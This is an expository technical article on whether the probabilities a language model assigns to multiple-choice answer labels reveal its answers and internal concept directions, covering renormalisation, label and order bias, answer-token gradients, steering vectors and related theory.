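# Multiple-choice answer tokens as a measure of concept representations in language models

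## What a multiple-choice measurement is and what it is meant to show

A multiple-choice measurement uses the probabilities a language model assigns to answer labels to find out what the model answers, and sometimes what it represents internally. The researcher writes a question, lists the permitted answers under labels such as A and B, ends the prompt where the answer should come, and reads how probable each label is as the continuation. Knowledge benchmarks use this procedure, as do surveys of the opinions, values and risk judgements that models express. Some researchers also compute the gradient, which is the direction of change in the model's internal state that would most quickly raise one label's score relative to the other's, and treat it as the direction in which the model stores the concept behind the question. This interpretation requires several assumptions beyond the one needed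 to treat a label as the model's answer.

### The parts of a model that the method touches

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is usually a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of them. Most current models are transformers, which are networks built from a stack of layers. A transformer maintains a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position, and every layer reads this vector and adds to it. The vector is called the residual stream, and *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) describes it as a communication channel that the layers share. Its value at a given layer is called a hidden state.

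After the last layer, the model computes a score for each token, called its logit, by taking the dot product of the hidden state at the final position and a fixed vector for that token, its unembedding vector. Softmax converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers over the whole vocabulary. The gap between two tokens' logits therefore equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. *MetaSteer* (2026) derives that, for any prompt, this gap depends on the final hidden state only through its dot product with one fixed vector, the difference between the two unembedding vectors. The relation is less simple for earlier layers because more computation follows them.

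Researchers in this literature also often use probes and steering. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from hidden states. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses a logistic regression as its probe, which converts a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state into a probability. Steering means adding a vector to the hidden state during a run and observing how the output changes. In the same paper, that vector is the difference between the mean hidden states of two groups of examples, multiplied by a chosen strength. Many researchers treat such a difference of means as an estimate of a concept direction, a direction in hidden states that is supposed to encode a concept. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) states the underlying assumption that moving a hidden state along the direction strengthens the concept.

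### One measurement, from prompt to number

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) uses a very easy test question. The prompt states that an object is white, asks for its colour, lists four colours under the letters A to D, and ends with the word "Answer", a colon and an opening bracket. The bracket makes a letter the natural continuation. With only two options, A for white and B for grey, this is a forced-choice prompt. The letters are option labels, arbitrary symbols that stand for an answer. The answer token is the token that the researcher reads as the model's answer. The answer encoding is the mapping of answers to letters, together with their order and wording.

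The researcher converts the prompt into tokens and runs the model once, which yields a logit for every token in the vocabulary at the last position. Suppose the logit of "A" is 12 and that of "B" is 10. The absolute values mean little, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged. What counts is the difference of 2. Renormalising over the two labels, which means dividing each label's probability by the sum of both, gives

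P(A, given A or B) = e^12 / (e^12 + e^10) = 1 / (1 + e^−2) ≈ 0.88

and 0.12 for B. The researcher reports that the model chose "white" with a probability of 0.88.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) made a similar measurement in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They gave four models the records of 768 patients and required a one-word answer, HIGH or LOW, for each patient's risk of diabetes. "HIGH", "High" and "high" are different tokens, and adding a leading space makes another, so they summed the probabilities of all the variants of each word, then divided the HIGH total by the sum of both totals. The two sets of variants together held at least 0.98 of the full probability distribution in every run, so the renormalised figures are very close to the probabilities the models assigned.

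### What renormalising leaves out

That check matters because the 0.88 in the worked case doesn't show how much probability the rest of the vocabulary holds. Suppose "A" and "B" together hold only 3% of the full distribution. If sampled freely, the model would begin with "A" about 2.6% of the time, with "B" about 0.4%, and with something else the other 97%, perhaps "The" as the start of a sentence. The renormalised result would still be 0.88 against 0.12, and the logit difference would still be 2, just as if the labels held 99.9%.

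*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple bound: the missing probability can change which answer wins only if it exceeds the gap between the top two answers. If the leading answer has 0.55 and the runner-up 0.35, then 0.10 lies outside the options. Even if all of it belonged to other wordings of the runner-up, the runner-up would reach only 0.45 and the leader would still win. In the 3% case, the gap between the labels is about 0.02 and the missing share is 0.97, so the bound cannot rule out a different winner.

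In real measurements, the share can be far lower than 3%. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) quoted a reading-comprehension question in a prompt, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of a hundred readers would get it right. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On one item, the model Qwen3-4B put almost all its probability on "A" because it had begun to answer the quoted question. The five numbers together held about five trillionths of the probability, but the scoring procedure still rescaled their probabilities to sum to one and returned a forecast. Over 240 passages, averaged across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts separated readers' right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (an AUC of 0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

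The usual fix is to write the opening of the model's reply, called a stem, so that the next token has to be an answer. With a stem, the AUC in the experiment by Guo and colleagues rose to 0.62, though the forecasts' squared error was still slightly worse than that of always guessing one half. The stem has a much larger effect on which tokens receive the probability. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) reports that without a stem, Llama-3.1-8B's most probable token across its full vocabulary was a valid label on 9.5% of questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on 2.4% from SciQ, a set of science questions. With the stem, the figures were 99.3% and 100%.

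Low coverage is a reason to doubt a score, but it does not prove the score is worthless. Guo and colleagues also examined a confidence measure that reads the tokens "True" and "False" after a model's own answer. On the Qwen3 models, those two tokens typically held less than a ten-millionth of the probability, yet their renormalised ratio still tended to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUC of 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. In the forecasting task, where the total probability was also tiny, the relative scores did not track correctness.

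Practice therefore varies. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) excludes cases in which the valid answers have a total probability below 0.90 from any analysis that needs the full distribution, while Guo and colleagues set their diagnostic floor at 0.5. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), a study of survey answers, uses the twenty most probable tokens, estimates a value for any label missing from them, and substitutes a uniform distribution if no label appears. Such a procedure returns a distribution over the answers for every question, even when the model would not have given any of those answers.

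### Labels, words and whole answers

In the content-word variant, researchers score a meaningful word instead of a label. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), for example, compares the logits of two one-word answers at the end of the prompt. This scores the answers directly rather than through letters, but each answer must fit into one token, and synonyms split the probability. In *Surface Form Competition* (2021), Holtzman, West and colleagues give the example of "computer" and "PC". A model may favour the right concept and still rank the listed word too low, because part of the probability went to the other word.

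Whole-answer scoring, often called cloze scoring, drops the list of options. The researcher appends each candidate answer to the question separately and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on those before it, or equivalently adds their logarithms. Each additional token multiplies the total by a number below one, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) therefore applies the standard correction, dividing the summed log-probability by the number of tokens. This can reverse a result. A one-token answer with a log-probability of −1.0 scores higher on the sum than a five-token answer with a total of −4.0, but lower on the average, because the longer answer averages −0.8 per token. Holtzman and colleagues proposed another correction, which compares each answer's probability with its probability in the same kind of context without the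 question, so that common phrases don't get an advantage from being common.

In cloze scoring, the prompt leaves out the competing options, so their order cannot matter, as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out. Cloze scoring also suits base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions and, according to *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026), typically need worked examples in the prompt before they produce labels. However, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) argues that cloze scoring confuses how likely a text is as an answer with how likely it is as ordinary English, takes more computation, and prevents the model from comparing the options. Labels avoid these problems, but they require the model both to solve the problem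 and to produce the symbol that stands for the solution, as Wong and colleagues put it. Linking the solution to its symbol is called symbol binding, and a wrong letter may come from a failure in either the solving or the binding. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (2024) found that the choice of scoring method affects the predictions.

### Why researchers use it

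Label scores have practical advantages. Each score takes one pass through the model and no text generation. The researcher reads the exact probability instead of estimating it by repeated sampling. Label scores also need no judge, whereas free-form replies have to go through a second language model or a purpose-built classifier before anyone can count them, which adds cost and errors.

The score is also differentiable, which makes it useful for studying a model's internals. A logit difference varies smoothly with the hidden states, so a researcher can compute its gradient with respect to any of them, which isn't possible with a choice among sampled words. Liu and colleagues used this gradient to estimate how much each token of a patient's record pushed the model towards HIGH or LOW.

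Most of this is not possible with commercial models. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that, at the time, ChatGPT exposed at most the five most probable tokens and Gemini exposed none. Computing gradients requires access to the weights. Measuring the number precisely also doesn't establish what it means.

### Three claims inside the word "valid"

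To call the method valid can mean at least three things, which need different evidence.

The weakest claim, the answer claim, is that the token with the higher score gives the model's answer. It holds if the model would give the same answer in its own words, and if the answer stays the same when the options' letters or order change. Known biases towards particular labels and positions put the second condition in doubt. Even a valid letter at the start of a reply can mislead. Cappelletti and colleagues mention a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", in which "A" is an article.

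The concept claim is that the answer reveals something the model represents internally. A reply of HIGH might come from a representation of the patient's risk, but it could also come from a general bias towards HIGH or from the prompt's wording. In a study by Liu and colleagues, probes of the models' internal states recovered patients' diabetes status about as well as conventional classifiers did. In every model, the probes also recovered which kind of error the prompt had described as more costly, although differences in wording explain part of this second result. The models' answers shifted correctly with the size of the stated costs in only 2 of 12 combinations of model and phrasing. In most combinations, someone looking only at the answers would have concluded that the models had not registered the costs.

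The strongest claim, the direction claim, is that the answer-token gradient is the direction in which the model encodes the concept. This gradient is the direction in a hidden state that most quickly raises one answer token's logit over the other's. Evaluating this claim requires distinguishing semantic content from output control. Semantic content is information about what the text means, and it stays the same when the answers change labels. Output control is influence on which token comes out, whatever that token stands for. If the letters in the white-object example are swapped so that B means white, a direction that encodes "white" should now favour "B", while one that merely promotes the letter "A" will still favour "A". With the original lettering alone, the two directions can't be told apart.

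Published papers vary in how carefully they make this distinction. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) searches for changes to hidden states that maximise the difference between two logits, and describes the result as a semantic shift. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, also derives a direction for each vocabulary token from the model's gradients, averaged over many prompts. However, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes these directions only as dispositions to say the token, which is a statement about output control. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the usual measure of steering, the change in the logit difference between two answer tokens. This measure is reasonable for a vector obtained another way, but it cannot make the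 distinction for the gradient of that difference, because a small step along the gradient raises the difference by construction.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studied vectors that cause a reasoning model to backtrack (abandon a line of thought and start again) and examined whether they simply raise the scores of words such as "wait" and "but". A vector from layer 10 of the base model induced backtracking even though it did not point towards those words. Vectors from later layers did point towards them but were less effective at inducing it. This evidence covers only one behaviour in one family of experiments.

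## Theory: what the gradient of an answer token can and cannot identify

Part of the direction claim can be settled with algebra, because the answer-token gradient has an exact formula at every layer. That formula determines where information about a concept could enter the gradient.

### At the last layer

Let z be the hidden state at the final position after the model's last normalisation step, and let u_A and u_B be the unembedding vectors of "A" and "B". The gap between their logits is a single dot product:

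logit(A) − logit(B) = (u_A − u_B) · z

The gradient of this expression with respect to z is u_A − u_B, which does not depend on the prompt. It is the same vector whether the prompt asks for the colour of an object or a patient's risk of diabetes, and it stays the same when the researcher swaps which answer each letter stands for. Anyone with the model's weights can compute it without running a prompt. Because the gradient is identical for every concept, it cannot identify any of them. The score can still carry information about the answer, because it depends on z.

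Researchers usually take hidden states from the residual stream before the final normalisation, which complicates the formula slightly. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the state's entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. For RMSNorm, the gradient with respect to the state h before normalisation is

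(1/ρ) [w − (w · ĥ) ĥ]

where w is u_A − u_B with each entry multiplied by its learned weight, ρ is the root mean square of h, and ĥ is h rescaled to length one. Layer normalisation gives the same form once the means are subtracted from w and h. The prompt therefore affects the gradient in two ways. It changes the length through ρ, and it removes the part of w that lies along h, because stretching the whole state has no effect on the output. The removal turns the gradient very little unless w and h are closely aligned. If their cosine is 0.2, the gradient keeps a cosine of √(1 − 0.04) ≈ 0.98 with w. The part that does vary is a multiple of the entire hidden state, which mixes everything the model holds at that position.

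### At earlier layers

Further back, the remaining layers lie between the hidden state and the logits. Their local effect is the Jacobian J, a matrix of derivatives giving how much each number in the final state changes when each number in the earlier state changes slightly. *CoRect* (2026) derives from the chain rule that the gradient of one token's logit is the transpose of J times that token's unembedding vector. For two answer tokens the gradient is therefore

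g = Jᵀ(u_A − u_B)

The vector u_A − u_B is still the same for all prompts, so anything specific to a concept has to enter through J.

The concept can enter the gradient through J. Suppose that the earlier state holds the colour the model has chosen, and that later layers look up the letter listed beside that colour. When A labels white, moving the state slightly towards "white" raises the logit of "A", so g has a component along the direction for white. But J also contains every other route to the letter, including any bias towards the first option. The gradient adds up these routes in proportion to their strength, and we cannot tell from a single gradient which part came from which route.

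Averaging gradients over prompts may make a concept harder to identify, because links between the concept and a letter that change sign from prompt to prompt tend to cancel. The Jacobian lens averages over both prompts and token positions (*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*), so the difference between its vectors for "A" and "B" is again a single direction for all prompts. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the gradients separate and summarises them in a subspace of at most 16 dimensions.

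### A toy model

A model with two internal variables is enough to show what happens when the letters change places. Let the logit difference between "A" and "B" be

L = 2sm + 5r

Here s is the concept value, +1 for white and −1 for grey. The label mapping m is +1 if A stands for white and −1 if A stands for grey, and r is a preference for the letter A, whatever it stands for. The product sm represents symbol binding. If the object is white, the concept adds 2 to L when A stands for white and subtracts 2 when A stands for grey. The numbers 2 and 5 are arbitrary.

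If s and r are perpendicular axes of the hidden state, the gradient along them is (2m, 5), with length √29, or about 5.39. Its cosine with the concept axis is 2/5.39 = 0.37 under the original lettering and −0.37 after the swap. A step of length one along the original gradient raises L by 5.39, of which the letter preference contributes 86%. If the researcher keeps this step and swaps the letters, L still rises by 3.9, but the increase now favours "grey".

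| Calculation | Model that binds labels | Model that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, A = white | (2, 5) | (0, 5) |
| Gradient, A = grey | (−2, 5) | (0, 5) |
| Average over both mappings | (0, 5) | (0, 5) |
| Average after multiplying by m | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |

A plain average of the gradients over both letterings removes the concept and leaves only output control. Balancing the letters is a standard remedy for letter bias, but it works only if the researcher scores answers by meaning rather than by letter. Multiplying each gradient by m before averaging does this, because it gives the gradient of the logit for "white" minus the logit for "grey", whichever letters they have. The letter preference then cancels and the concept remains. Decomposing the gradients into principal directions instead of averaging them would keep both axes, with the letter axis ranked first.

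In real models, the letter preference may not cancel exactly. If the sensitivity to it were 5 under one lettering and 4 under the other, the corrected average would be (2, 0.5). The correction also keeps any variable that later layers translate into a letter through the mapping. If the model answers "white" because the user hinted at it, the corrected gradient includes the influence of the hint as well as that of the colour. The corrected gradient therefore recovers a direction for the answer, and we need separate evidence to conclude that it is also a direction for the concept.

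In a model that doesn't bind symbols, the 2 becomes 0. Every gradient is then (0, 5), and no combination of them recovers the concept. GPT-2 appears not to bind symbols.

### Sensitivity and encoding

The right-hand column of the table doesn't imply that the model fails to represent colour, because a gradient measures sensitivity, which can exist without encoding and vice versa. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the state changes. A state encodes a variable if someone can read the variable from it.

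*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network in which a probe can decode values that the output does not use. The input is three numbers, i, j and k. One hidden unit holds i + j, another holds i + j + k, and a third holds k, but the output depends only on the unit with the full sum. A probe recovers i + j and k perfectly from the other two units. Changing those units has no effect on the output, so the output's gradient with respect to them is zero. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) similarly reports that, in controlled synthetic tests, probes extracted properties with high accuracy although the task did not require them.

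The reverse case matters more for answer tokens. If r in the toy model has nearly the same value in all natural text, a probe trained on natural hidden states would have almost no variation along r to learn from, yet the gradient still gives r a weight of 5. An intervention can therefore change the answer letter by pushing r to a value that ordinary prompts never produce.

*UNBIND* (2026), a method for making code models unlearn material, makes the same distinction. It detects the material with a direction based on the difference between two groups' mean states and the variation within each group. That direction does not measure how changing the state affects the loss on the target tokens, so the method constructs a separate output direction from gradients of that loss.

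To find out whether a model uses something it encodes, a researcher has to intervene. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the hidden state and measures the effect on behaviour. Removing any directions may do damage, so the method has a control that removes the same number of randomly chosen directions, according to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026). A property that a model uses may still have more than one encoding. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) points out that a probe may find a different encoding from the one the model relies on, and treats extractability as necessary but not sufficient for use.

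Some concept directions come from gradients that do not involve an answer token. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) trained predictors to output a concept label from hidden states, using as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept, and extracted directions from the predictors' gradients. The predictor's target is the concept label, so the calculation does not include u_A − u_B. Such a direction is evidence about encoding, with the usual limits of a probe.

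### When an output direction is a concept direction

A serious theoretical case for reading concepts from output tokens comes from work on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's vector space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that this is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) made one version precise and proved links between concept directions, probing and steering.

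In their theory a concept is something that can vary in isolation, and pairs of words that differ only in that respect define it. For gender, the pairs include "king" and "queen", and "man" and "woman". Suppose that the difference between the unembedding vectors in every pair points in one direction, γ. Then

logit("queen") − logit("king") = z · (u_queen − u_king) = α (z · γ)

with α a positive number that depends on the pair. The same direction predicts the choice within every pair, as an ideal probe would. Here the last-layer gradient really is the concept direction. It also has an advantage over a trained probe. If French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could pick up gender too, whereas γ would not.

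The proof needs the word pairs to share a direction, and the theory also assumes that the output word determines the concept's value, so that "king" always means male. Option labels violate the second assumption, because "A" means white in one prompt and grey in the next. One can still apply the theorem to the pair "A" and "B", but it then describes the identity of the letter, which agrees with the toy model. Content words such as HIGH and LOW come closer to satisfying the assumption, though a prompt that asks for the opposite of the patient's risk would break it. Even where the assumption holds, the concept is a property of the next word, which can be "the" in a passage about a queen.

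Steering requires a different vector from γ. Park, Choe and Veitch define it by comparing contexts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", which differ in the probability of the target concept, here gender, but not in other concepts. This vector has a positive dot product with γ and a dot product of zero with the output direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender. The dot product of γ with those directions may not be zero, so adding γ may change other concepts too.

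A concept's output direction and steering direction coincide only under a suitable inner product, the rule for measuring lengths and angles. The paper chooses an inner product that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, and proves that it converts each output direction into the matching steering direction. The theorem assumes that there are enough independent concepts to span the whole space. The paper's practical formula, which uses the inverse covariance matrix of the vocabulary's unembedding vectors, also assumes that independent concepts are uncorrelated across randomly chosen words. It sets a free parameter without a principled reason for the choice. The paper's experiments on LLaMA-2 support the theory, but a forum post, *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, challenges its thesis and questions the orthogonality it reports.

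Training doesn't determine which inner product is right. One can transform all hidden states by one matrix and all unembedding vectors by a compensating one so that the angles change but every probability stays the same. This matters for the answer-token gradient because the direction that raises the logit fastest depends on how step length is measured. In the toy model, replacing r with r′ = 5r changes the formula to L = 2sm + r′ and the gradient to (2m, 1). The gradient's cosine with the concept axis rises from 0.37 to 0.89, although the model is the same. The zeros in the table stay zero under this change of units, which makes them better evidence than the cosine.

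*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) measures a change to a hidden state by its effect on the model's predictions. It calls adding a probe vector to a hidden state a "type mismatch", because a probe acts on states and is not itself a state. The paper's alternative, dual steering, adds the probe vector to the average of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the next-token probabilities, and then finds the hidden state that produces the new average. Among all states with the required probe score, this one changes the output distribution least. In one example on Gemma-3-4B, ordinary steering towards third-person verbs shifted probability to unrelated tokens such as "to", while dual steering shifted it from "maintain" to "maintains".

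The theorem requires a probe that gives the correct concept probability across all states, which the authors call stringent. To show that unrelated output is preserved as well as possible, they also assume that the output distribution factorises into a part for the concept and a part for everything else. The theory covers only the final softmax layer.

In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended it to earlier layers. They carry a probe β back through the later layers as q = Jᵀβ, which has the same form as the answer-token gradient. They then measure how much a step changes the predicted distribution. To second order, this change is determined by G = JᵀHJ, where H is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the current prediction. The best step is along G†q, where G† is the pseudoinverse of G, and generally not along q. On GPT-2 Small, stepping along q disturbed unrelated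 output 1.30 times as much at the median as stepping along G†q. At early and middle layers, the ratio was 1.79 on Llama-3-8B and 2.45 on Qwen3-8B, but the difference was not significant at the deepest layers tested in those two models. All three concepts were verb forms, which are visible in the output word.

Correcting the gradient for the geometry of the output distribution does not fix the two-letter measurement. If "A" and "B" hold all the probability, with p on "A", then H is p(1 − p) times the outer product of u_A − u_B with itself. G is then proportional to ggᵀ, so the formula for the best step returns g, the ordinary gradient. When other tokens hold some probability, the correction limits changes to the distribution over those tokens, but it has no term that separates the meaning of the answer from its letter.

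### Why behaviour does not determine one vector

Finding a vector that changes the answers as intended doesn't establish that the model uses this vector to represent the concept, because many other vectors would produce the same change. In the toy model under the original lettering, the steps (2.5, 0) and (0, 1) both raise L by 5, but the first changes only the concept and the second only the letter preference. In a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions, a single logit difference leaves 4,095 dimensions unconstrained, because adding any vector perpendicular to g has no first-order effect on that difference.

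*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes the argument for all logits together. If the Jacobian from the hidden state to the logits sends some nonzero vector v₀ to zero, then adding any multiple of v₀ to a vector v leaves its effect on every token unchanged to first order, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v. The argument is sound for a single prompt. The paper's proof extends it to all prompts, but the Jacobian changes with the prompt, so a vector with no effect in one context may have an effect in another.

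Their experiments covered five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector barely changed the classifiers' scores for the resulting text. The mean difference was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the paper's threshold of 0.2. Vectors from two different extraction methods also gave similar scores, although their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. A small difference between two steered runs is weak evidence on its own, because it also arises when neither vector changes the score much.

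The logit results are less clear. For formality in Qwen, the steering vector moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9, so the Jacobian clearly does not send that perpendicular vector to zero. The paper emphasizes that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the logits even further. In Qwen, adding a vector moved them 0.67 to 0.73 times as far as replacing it did. But replacing the vector is also a larger change. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart, so we would expect a ratio of about 0.71 if the model were equally sensitive in all directions. Llama's ratios, 0.47 to 0.68, are better evidence of unequal sensitivity.

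The paper also estimates the size of the inert space from how hidden states vary over 200 prompts. This confuses encoding with sensitivity, because a direction in which states rarely vary can still affect the output. The paper acknowledges that it did not verify that the two spaces coincide. The experiments therefore show that different vectors can get similar scores from a trait classifier, but not that the vectors are equivalent inside the model. The algebra alone establishes the ambiguity for measurements that read only two answer tokens.

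Extra assumptions or data can reduce this ambiguity. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, an abstract that presents the same result, lists statistical independence, sparsity, validation in several environments and consistency across layers as conditions that allow a unique vector to be recovered. Changing the answer encoding also helps. After the letters are swapped in the toy model, the step (2.5, 0) lowers L by 5 while (0, 1) still raises it by 5, so measuring the change in L under both encodings determines both components of any step. In 4,096 dimensions, the same two measurements leave 4,094 dimensions undetermined. A re-encoding test can therefore refute the claim that a vector carries the concept, but it cannot show that the vector is the only candidate.

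## Behavioural tests: whether the answer token stands for the model's answer

Researchers can test whether the answer token stands for the model's answer without looking inside the model. They keep the question the same, change only the prompt or the scoring, and check whether the answer changes. If a measurement fails these tests, there is little reason to interpret its gradient, though the tests cannot locate a concept direction.

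### Label and order bias

Letters avoid the problem of different wordings of one answer competing for probability, which Holtzman and colleagues described in 2021. But Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, reported that models favour particular labels, so moving the correct answer to another position can change whether the model chooses it. They measured this selection bias by computing the model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is A, B, C or D, then taking the standard deviation of the four accuracies. If the correct answers are placed at random, a model with no preference among labels should have similar accuracy for all four.

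In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) also measured the instability for each question. They shuffled the options repeatedly while leaving the letters in place, and computed the entropy of the model's chosen answers. The entropy is 0 if the model picks the same answer every time and 1 bit if it splits evenly between two. On MMLU, the entropy of the letter choices was 0.52 bits for Mistral-7B-Instruct, 0.87 for Gemma-7B-Instruct and 1.04 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Reordering the options made every model's answers vary more than typos or swapped words in the question did.

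The standard remedy is to balance the letters, also called counterbalancing. Suppose c is the model's preference for the answer "white" and b is its preference for the letter A or for the first position. If the log-odds of "A" over "B" are b + c when A means white and b − c after the swap, half the difference between them is c.

The measured preference depends on how the researcher combines the results from the two encodings. Let c be 0.5 and b be 5, so the log-odds of "A" are 5.5 and 4.5. The model picks "A" both times, which means it chooses white once and grey once. The probability of "white" is 0.996 under the first encoding and 0.011 under the second, which averages to 0.50. Half the difference in log-odds is 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62 for "white". Only this last calculation recovers the preference, because the bias is additive in log-odds but not in probabilities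 or choices.

As with the gradients, the bias cancels only if b stays the same when the options move. If the bias towards the first position is 4 when "white" stands there and 6 when "grey" does, the log-odds become 4.5 and 5.5, and half their difference is −0.5. The corrected score now indicates a preference for "grey", although c hasn't changed. Varying the letters and the order separately shows which of the two causes the bias, but it doesn't remove an interaction between position and content. A corrected score near zero could mean either that the model has no preference between the answers or that it doesn't bind symbols.

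The bias varies in severity. In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose the moral of each of 709 fables from five candidates. The choice of labels had little effect on the results, although some open-weight models favoured particular tokens. Comparing the labels' probabilities gave results equivalent to reading the first token the model generated.

### When the first token and the written reply disagree

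A model trained for conversation may begin its reply with "Sure" or decline to answer, but the scoring procedure still ranks the option letters at the first position. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the top-ranked letter with the answer in the full reply, using a classifier to assign each reply to an option. On 414 questions from opinion surveys, the two differed in up to 66.2% of cases for Llama-2-7B-Chat and in 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals accounted for much of the disagreement, but a considerable part remained after excluding them.

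On MMLU, the scoring method changed the measured accuracy of some models and hardly affected others. *Look at the Text* gives these figures for four models:

| Model | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by written reply | Answers that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 30.2% | 50.8% | 56.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 34.9% | 43.1% | 51.4% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 40.2% | 47.6% | 35.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 53.2% | 53.6% | 10.2% |

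MMLU has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. Gemma scores only slightly higher when judged by its first token. Mistral's accuracy is almost the same under the two scoring methods, but the answers differ on one question in ten, so similar accuracy doesn't establish that two methods give the same answers.

The prompt told the models to give only a single letter, but Gemma usually began with "Answer" and a colon, which put the letter at the third token. The experiment used greedy decoding, in which the model always emits its most probable token. The two methods therefore agree whenever the first token is a letter meant as the choice. Apart from classification errors, they disagree only when the reply begins with something else or with a letter that isn't meant as the choice. Reading Gemma's third token and Llama's second instead of the first made the letter scores slightly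 more robust, though still less robust than the written replies.

Correcting for label bias did not close the gap between letter scores and written replies either. Wang and colleagues applied PriDe, a method from Zheng and colleagues that separates a model's preference for a label from the rest of its first-token probability. PriDe reduced Mistral's bias and improved its accuracy. For Gemma and Llama-2-7B, whose letter scores and written replies gave different answers more than half the time, the written replies remained more accurate than the corrected letter scores and showed less selection bias. Correcting a preference for "A" can't help much if the model has not yet computed its answer at the position being scored.

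An example in the prompt can also shift the model's top-ranked letter more than its written answers. In *My Answer is C*, one prompt illustrated the format with a dummy question whose answer was "C". With this prompt, Llama-2-70B-Chat ranked "C" highest about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt only asked it to start with a letter. Its written replies were spread more evenly over the options. When the example read "A/B/C" instead, both the letters and the written replies shifted towards A and B.

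The written reply is not always the better measurement. Over ten orderings of the survey options, under the least restrictive instruction, the entropy of Llama-2-7B-Chat's choices was 1.19 by first token and 0.41 by text, where lower entropy means more consistent choices. But this model refused about half the survey questions in some conditions, and a model that always refuses has an entropy of zero, so refusals may explain some of the text's apparent consistency. Mixtral-8x7B refused less, and its choices were more consistent by first token (0.52) than by text (0.68). Llama-2-7B-Chat also refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, so it failed that subject completely when judged by text, while the letter scores still produced answers. A researcher may prefer the letter scores for studying what the model knows, but should count the refusals when studying how it behaves with users.

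All these models date from 2023 and early 2024. Disagreement fell steeply with size among the Llama 2 models and was 9.0% for Mixtral on MMLU, so these rates are not a reliable guide to newer systems. Comparing a sample of full replies with the letter scores is still an easy test to run on any model.

### Writing the opening of the reply

Starting the model's answer with a stem, which Cappelletti and colleagues call output prefilling, avoids most of these openings. Their default stem is "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". They tested it on eight models and 14 benchmarks. The average gain in accuracy over ordinary first-token scoring ranged from 1.8 percentage points for Ministral-8B to 25.9 for Gemma-2-9B.

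With the stem, Gemma-2-9B's score on the science questions of SciQ rose from 31.8% to 98.3%. The stem contains no scientific information, so the original score had mostly measured how the model begins a reply. Asking for a direct answer in the prompt raised the score to 98.1%, but such requests were less reliable than the stem. On MMLU, the request lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's accuracy from 65.1% to 58.1%, while the stem raised it to 66.0%. The stem sometimes lowered scores too, as when Gemma-7B fell from 77.5% to 64.3% on Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions.

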